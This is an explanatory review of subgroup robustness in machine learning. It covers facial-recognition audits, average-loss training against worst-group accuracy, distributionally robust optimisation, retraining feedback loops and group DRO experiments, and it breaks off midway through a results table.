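# Do flexible machine-learning models fail particular subgroups, and does distributionally robust training help?

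## Subgroups, average loss and worst-group accuracy

A machine-learning model can be accurate for most people but unreliable for an identifiable group, such as women, speakers of one dialect or patients at one hospital. Research on subgroup robustness covers why this happens and how to train models that avoid it. Much of it examines whether flexible models, which have enough capacity to fit every training example, fail small groups more often than simpler models do, and whether it helps to train a model for the group it serves worst instead of for the average.

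### An early audit and its successors

A well-known early example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The test used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy was 93.7% for Microsoft, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM. Error rates on darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% respectively, while no product's error rate on lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits and accounted for at least 61% of each product's mistakes.

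Lower-quality photographs from some countries might have explained this, so the two researchers looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting. In these portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

Overall accuracy also depends on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, only 4.4% of the subjects were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If the test set had IJB-A's mix of people and Microsoft's error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall accuracy would be about 97.8%, four points higher. The audit cannot show whether the models' flexibility contributed to the failure, because the companies did not disclose their training data and described their methods only vaguely.

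In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products after each company had released a new version, and found that error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% on darker-skinned women.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asian countries showed no such difference between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matters, although NIST did not investigate causes. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic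 disparities*, reported that the differences between groups remained in NIST's latest results.

Changing the match threshold of facial recognition software can move a gap between groups from one kind of error to another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search the national database of custody photographs. At one threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly produced a candidate 0.04% of the time for white subjects and 9.9% of the time for Black women. A stricter threshold removed false matches for every group, but in searches for people who were in the database, the software then found the right person 97.9% of the time for Asian subjects and only 86.9% of the time for Black subjects. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) announced a replacement that police can use at settings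 with no significant variation between groups. For another system, the *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds considered.

Figures of this kind still come mainly from outside evaluators. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with model releases and 248 later sources. They found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, while outside evaluators covered performance disparities more broadly and rigorously.

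### Average loss and the worst-served group

Developers usually train a model by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, and the number is larger the more wrong the prediction is. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$, the model's adjustable numbers, that make the mean loss over the $n$ training examples as low as possible:

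$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y_i$ is its correct label.

A group is a part of the data that shares some attribute, such as sex, language or image background. Researchers often combine the attribute with the label, so cows on grass and cows on beaches are two groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes each input as a combination of core features, which are relevant to the label, and other attributes. The cow's shape is a core feature, and the grass is a spurious attribute if it only happens to occur with the label "cow" in the training photographs.

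Average-loss training weights each group by its share of the data, so it can neglect a small group without anyone intending it. If one group makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, a change that lowers the large group's loss by 0.01 reduces the average loss as long as it raises the small group's loss by less than 0.19.

Accuracy averages in the same way. If a model is 98% accurate for 95% of people and 40% accurate for the other 5%, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1%. Two other measures bring out what the average hides. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst, here 40%. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, here 58 percentage points. These two measures can move in different directions, as some invented models show:

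| Model | Accuracy on the 95% | Accuracy on the 5% | Average | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 95.1% | 40% | 58 points |
| B | 85% | 35% | 82.5% | 35% | 50 points |
| C | 96% | 60% | 94.2% | 60% | 36 points |
| D | 70% | 40% | 68.5% | 40% | 30 points |

Replacing model B with model A helps both groups but widens the gap between them. Replacing A with D narrows the gap by 28 points but helps neither group, which critics call levelling down. Replacing A with C lowers average accuracy by less than one point and raises the small group's accuracy by 20 points. The gap is therefore a poor guide on its own. Ratios have the same problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's. By that measure, replacing B with A looks very harmful, because the ratio rises from about 4 to 30.

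Worst-group figures are also less certain than averages, because the worst-served group is often small. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 60 of the 401 volunteers were Black women, and their 9.9% false-match rate had a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for all volunteers.

### What makes a model flexible

The most obvious way to make a model more flexible is to add parameters, for instance by widening a neural network's layers. The model can then represent more complicated relations between input and label.

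A developer can also weaken regularisation, which is anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions. One common form penalises large parameters, so that training minimises the mean loss plus $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the parameters grow, and the model can then fit individual examples more closely.

Training for longer has a similar effect. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns early and fit unusual or mislabelled examples late, so stopping early leaves many of those examples unfitted.

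Model size, regularisation and training length can vary independently. A very large network with strong regularisation may fit its training data less closely than a small one trained to convergence. Evidence that larger models have wider subgroup gaps therefore does not establish whether weaker regularisation or longer training also widens them.

There is a good argument that flexibility should help small groups. A lender might approve anyone with a credit score above a single cut-off, even though the best cut-off is 50 for one group and 70 for another. Any single cut-off leads to wrong decisions for some people, and average-loss training will put it near 50 if the first group is much larger. A model that can use two cut-offs avoids this conflict, provided its inputs carry some information about group membership. A model that fits every training example has no errors to trade between groups,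 at least on the training data.

The opposing argument is that a flexible model can fit an example without learning anything general from it. The model may rely on a spurious attribute for the common cases and memorise the few examples from the rare group that contradict it. For example, a model that uses the background to recognise cows could memorise every training image of a cow on a beach, yet misclassify most new ones. A rigid model has less capacity to memorise such exceptions.

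In both arguments, a flexible model can do well for every group on the training data, but they differ on how well it does for new people. The outcome probably depends on how many examples the rare group has and how well the spurious attribute predicts the label. If so, there is no reason to expect the same answer for all models and datasets.

### Three meanings of "amplify"

Researchers often write that a model amplifies a disparity, and they do not all mean the same thing.

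Some people mean that the gap grows over successive rounds of retraining. If badly served users stop using a product, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the new model may serve those who remain even worse. Testing this requires following the same system, or a simulation of it, over time.

Others mean that the gap is larger for a larger model than for a smaller one trained on the same data.

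Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compare training one model on two groups with training a separate model on each. In their illustration, a straight line can separate the two classes in one group, while the other group needs a curved boundary. The separate models will already differ in accuracy because one task is harder. If the joint model has a larger accuracy gap than the separate models, Bell and Sagun call the result difficulty amplification. For example, if the separate models reach 95% and 85% and the joint model reaches 95% and 75%, the harder task accounts for ten points of the joint model's gap and joint training adds the other ten.

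*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyses the same comparison mathematically for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, applied to random projections of the inputs. The theory predicts Bell and Sagun's observation that joint training can widen a gap even when the groups are equal in size and there is no spurious correlation. It also suggests that overparameterisation widens the gap when there are more features than training examples. This gives some support to the pessimistic view of flexibility, but the model is much simpler than the networks in commercial use.

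A result in one of these senses does not imply the same result in another. For example, if a larger model has a wider gap, but models of that size trained separately on each subgroup differ just as much, then size amplified the gap and joint training did not. Each of the nine cases below therefore includes a note on which sense it tests.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) also uses the phrase "bias amplification", but for a model that makes certain predictions for some groups more often than expected from the training data, rather than for an accuracy gap. For example, a model might label 80% of the women in a set of photographs as cooking when the expected figure is 70%. In the paper's experiments, the strength of this effect was correlated with model capacity, among other things, and the effect appeared mainly when group membership was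 easier to recognise than the correct class.

### Training for the worst case

Average-loss training takes the mix of people in the training data as given. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) allows for other mixes. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible data distributions, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the model whose highest expected loss over that set is as low as possible:

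$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The expectation in the formula is the model's mean loss on examples drawn from a distribution $Q$. The maximum is the highest mean loss across the distributions in the set, and the minimum selects the model for which this maximum is lowest.

What DRO minimises depends on the uncertainty set. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as average-loss training. If it contains every mixture of some known groups, the method is called group DRO, and Yang and colleagues note that it amounts to minimising the loss of the worst group. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) explain why in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the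 group with the highest loss. With group losses of 0.1 and 0.9, a mixture of 95% and 5% has a loss of 0.14, while the worst mixture is entirely the second group and has a loss of 0.9.

Group DRO needs labels showing which group each training example belongs to. A developer without them can choose a different set of distributions, such as all those within some distance of the training data. This can protect groups that nobody has identified. It can also make training focus on mislabelled examples or outliers, because the set may include distributions that give them extra weight.

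The formula uses loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise directly. The underlying aim is to make worst-group accuracy as high as possible. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues link this aim to the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which ranks arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them.

When a flexible model fits every training example almost perfectly, its training loss is near zero in every group, including the worst. Group DRO then does little to favour a model that has learned the core features over one that has memorised the exceptions.

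## A text autocomplete retrained on its own users

Developers often retrain a deployed model on data from the people who use it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies how this can amplify disparities over time, as badly served users leave and the next model has less data from their group. One example is a speech recogniser that makes more errors for people with minority accents. The paper does not compare models of different sizes.

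### How a group shrinks

In the paper's mathematical model, group $k$ has an expected $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ users in round $t$. A retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of them who stay, which falls as the group's expected loss $R_k$ rises, and $b_k$ new users arrive each round:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

A group with 1,000 users, 70% retention and 100 arrivals would have 800 users in the next round. The developer trains the next model on the current users, so a group whose share has fallen counts for less in the average loss.

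A system like this can start out treating two groups equally and still drift toward treating them unequally. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, and the correct answer $Z$ is −1 for half of the users and 1 for the other half. With the squared loss $(\theta - Z)^2$, average-loss training sets $\theta$ to the mean answer, 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. The group sizes then stay equal unless something disturbs them, such as chance variation in who turns up.

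For $K$ groups with equal sizes and equal losses, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a small disturbance will grow if

$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^{\top}\big) > \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}$$

The left side measures how much a change in the mix of users shifts the groups' losses after retraining. Here $\nabla L$ lists how fast each group's loss changes with $\theta$, $H$ is the second derivative of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. The right side measures how strongly the user numbers return to balance. It is high when many users leave each round, because equal numbers of newcomers replace them, and low when retention is very sensitive to loss.

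In the example, the two groups' losses change at rates of 2 and −2, and $H$ is 2, so the left side is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. With the retention function $\nu(x) = e^{-x}$, the right side is $2(e-1)$, or about 3.4. The left side is larger, so the fair solution is unstable. A small imbalance grows by about 10% each round, doubling roughly every seven rounds. The estimate eventually approaches the larger group's answer. The smaller group's loss is then close to 4, and fewer than 2% of its users stay from one round to the next, compared with 37% at the fair solution.

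This result depends on the retention function. With $\nu(x) = e^{-2x}$, users leave more quickly, but the right side rises to about 6.4 and the fair solution becomes stable. About 86% of users leave each round, and the even flow of newcomers restores the balance. In median estimation, which uses the absolute loss $|\theta - Z|$, the fair solution is unstable under any retention function, because the best estimate jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as the groups differ slightly in size.

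### Protecting groups without labels

Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the developer does not know who belongs to which group, or even how many groups there are. The developer only needs a lower bound on the share of the smallest group. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution $Q$ within a certain chi-square divergence of the training distribution $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-1)^2\big] \le r, \qquad L = \frac{dQ}{dP}$$

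The ratio $L$ is how many times as common an example is under $Q$ as under $P$. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, no example can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common within the group as it is overall. For any group that is at most half the population, $(L-1)^2$ therefore never exceeds $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, so a ball with that radius contains the group's distribution. The radius is 16 for a 20% group and 9,801 for a 1% group. The loss of any group of that size is then at most the highest expected loss over the ball, so a model that keeps this maximum low also keeps the group's loss low.

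These radii are larger than necessary. Since $L$ averages 1 and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, the mean of $L^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$, so a radius of $1/\alpha - 1$ is enough. That is 4 for a 20% group and 99 for a 1% group. A larger radius lets training concentrate on fewer examples. A distribution spread evenly over a fraction $f$ of the data has a divergence of $1/f - 1$, so a radius of 4 lets training put all the weight on the hardest 20% of examples, and a radius of 9,801 lets it put all the weight on one example in 9,802.

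Searching over every distribution in the ball would be slow, but there is a simpler equivalent formula, called the dual. For any threshold $\eta$, the expected loss under $Q$ is $\eta$ plus the weighted average of the differences from it, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that average:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)] \le \eta + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}$$

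The subscript plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Within the ball, $\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]$ is at most $1+r$, and the best choice of $\eta$ makes the bound exact:

$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+r}\;\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]\big)^{1/2} + \eta\Big\}$$

Examples with losses below the threshold have no influence. For the rest, the formula squares the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a loss of 0.9 contributes nothing, a loss of 1.5 contributes 0.25 and a loss of 3 contributes 4.

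Hashimoto and colleagues write $\sqrt{1+2r}$ where this formula has $\sqrt{1+r}$. They took the dual from Duchi and Namkoong's *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), which defines the divergence with an extra factor of ½. Their version is still a valid upper bound, equivalent to doubling the radius. For a fixed threshold, the constant doesn't affect which model comes out best, and Duchi and Namkoong suggest tuning the threshold.

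Another common choice is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure of risk used in finance. CVaR DRO minimises the mean loss over the hardest fraction $\alpha$ of examples, such as the hardest 10%. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution in which no example is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as in the training data. The dual has the same form, except that the excess above the threshold counts in proportion instead of being squared:

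$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] + \eta\Big\}$$

CVaR is also an upper bound on the loss of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$, and it is never higher than the chi-square version with the radius given above.

Both methods protect groups within a single round. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that if the robust loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below the chosen minimum. The required level depends on the retention function and the arrival rates, which developers seldom know, and the researchers acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice.

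### The simulation and the autocomplete

In the paper's simulation, a linear classifier separates two classes of points from two groups, each of which gains 1,000 new points per round. One line is accurate for both groups, but the line that is best for one group is only 50% accurate on the other. The fraction of each group's users who leave equals that group's error rate. With average-loss training, both groups started with similar, high accuracy, but in most runs the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With chi-square DRO, it stayed at about 80%, and at 75% when the minority made up only 1% of the data.

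The researchers used 366,361 tweets that earlier work had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. For the autocomplete, they trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. They used five training mixes, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the tweets, and trained on each mix with both average loss and DRO, which gave ten systems.

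Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then retyped ten tweets using an on-screen keyboard with suggestions from one of the systems. The researchers collected 50 responses for each combination of system and dialect, or 1,000 in all. Workers rated how happy they were with the task from 1 to 5. They also answered whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing, which the researchers used to measure retention.

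From these answers the researchers estimated satisfaction and retention for every possible mix of users, and calculated how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority. If $b$ newcomers join a group each round and a fraction $\nu$ of its users stay, the group levels off at $b/(1-\nu)$ users, so raising retention from 0.7 to 0.85 would double its eventual size.

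In the survey, no user left a service and no developer retrained a model on those who remained. The researchers also assigned a dialect to each respondent instead of recruiting its speakers. Under DRO, the minority group was happier than the majority, which was not expected from the training loss. Respondents' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The survey is reasonable evidence that DRO improved the suggestions for minority-dialect tweets, but weaker evidence about what would happen over many rounds of retraining.

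All of these models are simple (a single number, a straight line and a table of word pairs), so collapse over time does not require a flexible model. In the first two, rigidity is part of the problem, as it was for the lender with a single cut-off.

### When robust training changes nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raised a serious objection to this kind of DRO for classification. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst distribution in the ball gives extra weight to all the misclassified examples, whichever group they come from. For an error rate $e$ and a chi-square radius $r$, the worst-case error is $e + \sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$, up to a maximum of 100%. With a radius of 1, an overall error rate of 10% gives a worst-case error of 40%, whether the mistakes are spread evenly or all fall on one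 group. With the radius of 16 that the 2018 paper prescribes for a 20% group, every classifier with an error rate above 5.9% has a worst-case error of 100%. This measure therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as average error, except that many of them tie.

This result does not cover the smoother losses that developers use in training, but Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems that do. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO with standard classification losses can lead to the same decisions as average-loss training. For a binary classifier with limited capacity and limited data, any DRO solution is also a possible solution of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

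Hashimoto and colleagues reply that the robust loss is still an upper bound on every group's loss, even if a loose one. Their linear classifier also shows that DRO can change the outcome when a model cannot fit all the data. The objection is weaker for tasks such as predicting a quantity, where the developer cares about the same loss in training and in use. Where it applies, it suggests that DRO without group labels will help least with very flexible classifiers.

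Hu and colleagues propose that the developer sort the training examples into categories and let only the categories' shares vary, which is close to group DRO. They tested this on four datasets with linear models, measuring error under the worst allowed mix of subcategories. On all four, ordinary DRO did worse than average-loss training and the structured version did better. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case errors were 60.1% for ordinary DRO, 52.1% for average-loss training and 43.0% for the structured version. But with the structured version, error on the original mix nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

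### Telling a minority from an outlier

A high loss alone does not show whether an example comes from a neglected group or is mislabelled or corrupted. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested CVaR and chi-square DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both methods had lower worst-group accuracy than average-loss training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples, in five steps, and both methods became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the instability came back, while average-loss training got only slightly worse.

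Their remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair. Worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with average-loss training, 66.4% with CVaR DRO and 72.2% with the DORO version of CVaR. On a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%.

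DORO leaves the question partly open because the examples it discards might come from the minority. The smallest of the 16 groups in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, and in several of the experiments DORO discarded 1% of each batch. Worst-group accuracy was highest when it discarded 0.5%, and fell when it discarded much more. DORO trains without group labels, but the researchers used group labels in the validation data to decide which trained model to keep, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. Model selection remains an active problem, which *ProME* (2026) addresses together with training.

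*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) proves guarantees for training when an adversary has corrupted a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. Its method estimates the worst-case loss with an error proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The method covers linear predictors with certain convex losses, not deep networks. It measures the distance between distributions by how far examples would have to move, so it protects against a different set of changes than reweighting the data to make a minority more common.

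Recent experiments still find large failures. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a model trained with CVaR DRO had a mean accuracy of 83.5% but only 23.0% on the worst of 16 groups. A method that set outliers aside and then protected known groups did far better. Compared with average-loss training, it raised worst-group accuracy by 49.4 points and lowered mean accuracy by 6.3 points.

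That method needs group labels, so it protects only the groups that are labeled. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that robust training on the known groups may not help an omitted group, and may even leave it worse off than average-loss training would. This is the main reason to keep working on methods that don't need labels. One alternative is to estimate the hidden groups from the data, as *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) does. On US census survey data, its worst-group results improved as training put more weight on the worst group, with little loss in overall performance.

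### Rawls's difference principle and high-stakes decisions

Hashimoto and colleagues present their method as an application of Rawls's max-min criterion, also known as the difference principle, with accuracy as the resource to distribute. Rawls also argued that such an arrangement would be stable because minorities would have reason to support it. The retention model makes this concrete by assuming that people who receive good service stay.

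The comparison raises the standard criticisms of Rawls, which the researchers list without trying to resolve. Some critics think his principle is extremely risk-averse, or that it focuses on an abstract worst-off group instead of real groups and individuals. The economist John Harsanyi preferred a utilitarianism in which extra benefits count for less the better off someone already is. Chi-square DRO arguably lies between Rawls's and Harsanyi's views, since it counts everyone above the loss threshold and gives more weight to higher losses.

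*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, notes that worst-case training is not guaranteed to improve measures that compare groups, although some studies have found that it did.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The people with the highest losses may not belong to the demographic groups that have historically faced discrimination, so a low robust loss would not show that the system treats those groups fairly. The method suits products such as autocomplete, where the aim is good service for everyone and the developer has no demographic data.

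### Later work on retraining loops

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when retraining stabilizes. In one example, a model consisting of a single number serves two groups that make up 70% and 30% of its users. The first update raises the larger group's share to 74%. Eventually no one from the smaller group is left, which shows that a system can be stable because it has lost a group.

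The same paper argues that repeated DRO may never settle, and gives an example where the estimate alternates between 0.2 and −0.2. The estimate alternates only if the developer computes DRO by updating the worst-case distribution and the model in turn. Solving the same problem exactly gives an estimate of 0 in the first round, which is equally good for both groups, and the estimate stays at 0 in later rounds.

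Jin and colleagues instead propose penalizing high group losses. One of their tests used a small neural network that classified handwritten digits over 50 rounds. The penalty reduced the disparity between groups, but some runs were unstable.

Some feedback loops reduce disparities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommender system that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item. When the system received new information about users' interests as feedback, the error almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. When it learned only from the items it had recommended, its data became representative of one group after a few steps but took much longer to become representative of the other.

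To measure the effect of retraining itself, a study needs a comparison with a model that is not retrained. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) runs each recommendation algorithm twice, once with regular retraining and once with training only at the start, and attributes the difference to the feedback loop. The autocomplete study had no such comparison because it retrained its models under both training methods.

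Hardt (2026) analysed loops in which predictions influence outcomes, as when a video site promotes the videos it expects people to watch, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If the outcome depends on the previous prediction with strength $\beta$, and training includes a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large predictions, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from equilibrium by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. With $\beta = 1.5$, the distance grows by 50% per round without a penalty but shrinks to 37.5% of its previous value when $\delta = 3$. Regularisation can therefore stabilise retraining, which is a reason to be cautious about weakening it even when memorising examples is not a concern.

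Hardt's analysis also supports the argument that flexibility can help. If a predictor can give any answer for any input, the best answer for each kind of user does not depend on how often that kind appears. A shrinking group would then keep the same service, given unlimited data, provided that the inputs distinguish it from other groups and that it never disappears completely. In a finite sample, though, the developer has fewer examples of a smaller group from which to learn the right answer.

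## Group DRO on bird photographs, faces and sentence pairs

A developer who knows which group each training example belongs to can train for those groups directly, instead of protecting every possible minority of a certain size. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this with deep neural networks that could fit every training example, unlike the models in most earlier work on DRO. On two of their three tasks, group DRO made almost no difference until they also stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly.

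The study is relevant to whether more flexible models have larger gaps between groups, but the researchers varied only regularisation and training length, not network size. They did not examine retraining on a changing user base or compare joint and separate training.

### Three datasets with misleading cues

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

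In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is sex. Blond men are in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, and only 6% of the blond people are men, according to *BARACK* (2022). A model can therefore do well on average by treating a masculine face as evidence against blond hair.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the contradictions by adding a negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a cue for contradiction. The cue fails for a pair such as "The shop was empty" and "Nobody was in the shop". The researchers formed six groups by combining the three labels with whether these words were present. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation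 and follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

The smallest group therefore makes up about 1% of the training data in each dataset. For Waterbirds, the researchers built validation and test sets in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, because a skewed test set would have too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group well. They acknowledge that a real validation set would probably be as skewed as the training set, which would make it harder to choose good settings.

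### The worst-group objective

The loss on a mixture of groups is an average of the group losses, so the worst mixture is always the worst group on its own. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest group loss in the training data:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The model never receives the group label as an input, so it can make predictions for examples whose group is unknown.

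A flexible network can make this objective useless. The average training loss is a weighted sum of the group losses, none of which can be negative, so no group's loss can exceed the average divided by that group's share of the training data. If the average loss on Waterbirds is 0.0001, the loss on the 56 waterbirds on land is at most 0.009. If the average is zero, every group's loss is also zero, and group DRO cannot lower it.

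The same network may still misclassify most new photographs of waterbirds on land. Neither objective measures a group's generalisation gap, which is the difference between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns that group DRO can produce a classifier about as biased as one from average-loss training.

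### The training algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset before every update. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
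3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta)$.

Step 2 is an exponentiated-gradient update. In practice, the algorithm processes a batch of examples at a time. Suppose a batch contains two equally weighted groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.5, and $\eta_q$ is 0.5. The first weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.1} = 0.553$ and the second becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.75} = 1.059$. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.34 and 0.66, so the next gradient step counts the second group's loss almost twice as much as the first's. If the losses stayed the same, five such updates would give the second group 96% of the weight. The weights shift back if the first group's loss becomes higher than the second's.

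An earlier algorithm put all the emphasis on whichever group currently had the highest average loss, and the researchers sometimes found it unstable. Their gradual version differs from ordinary training by less than 5% in training time. With a large step size and a small dataset, it can still fail by putting nearly all the weight on a single hard group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes this problem in medical scans, where one group had only five training examples, and prevents it with a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality.

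Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss after $T$ steps exceeds the lowest worst-group loss that any parameters could achieve. For $m$ groups,

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}}$$

The constants $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the steepness of the loss and the loss itself. The result applies to the average of the parameters over all the steps. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and increasing the number of groups from 4 to 64 makes the bound at least 16 times as high.

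The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, which roughly means that it is shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for such networks comes from experiments. The theorem also covers only the distributions that training samples from. If training always draws one group's examples from the same 56 photographs, the theorem limits the loss on those photographs but not on new ones.

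### Results with standard regularisation

The researchers started from networks that other teams had trained on large general datasets, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them further on each task. They first trained for a long time with the usual settings, making 300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI. They then repeated the experiment with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and with much shorter training. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

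| Setting | Dataset | Average loss, training data | Group DRO, training data | Average loss, test data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
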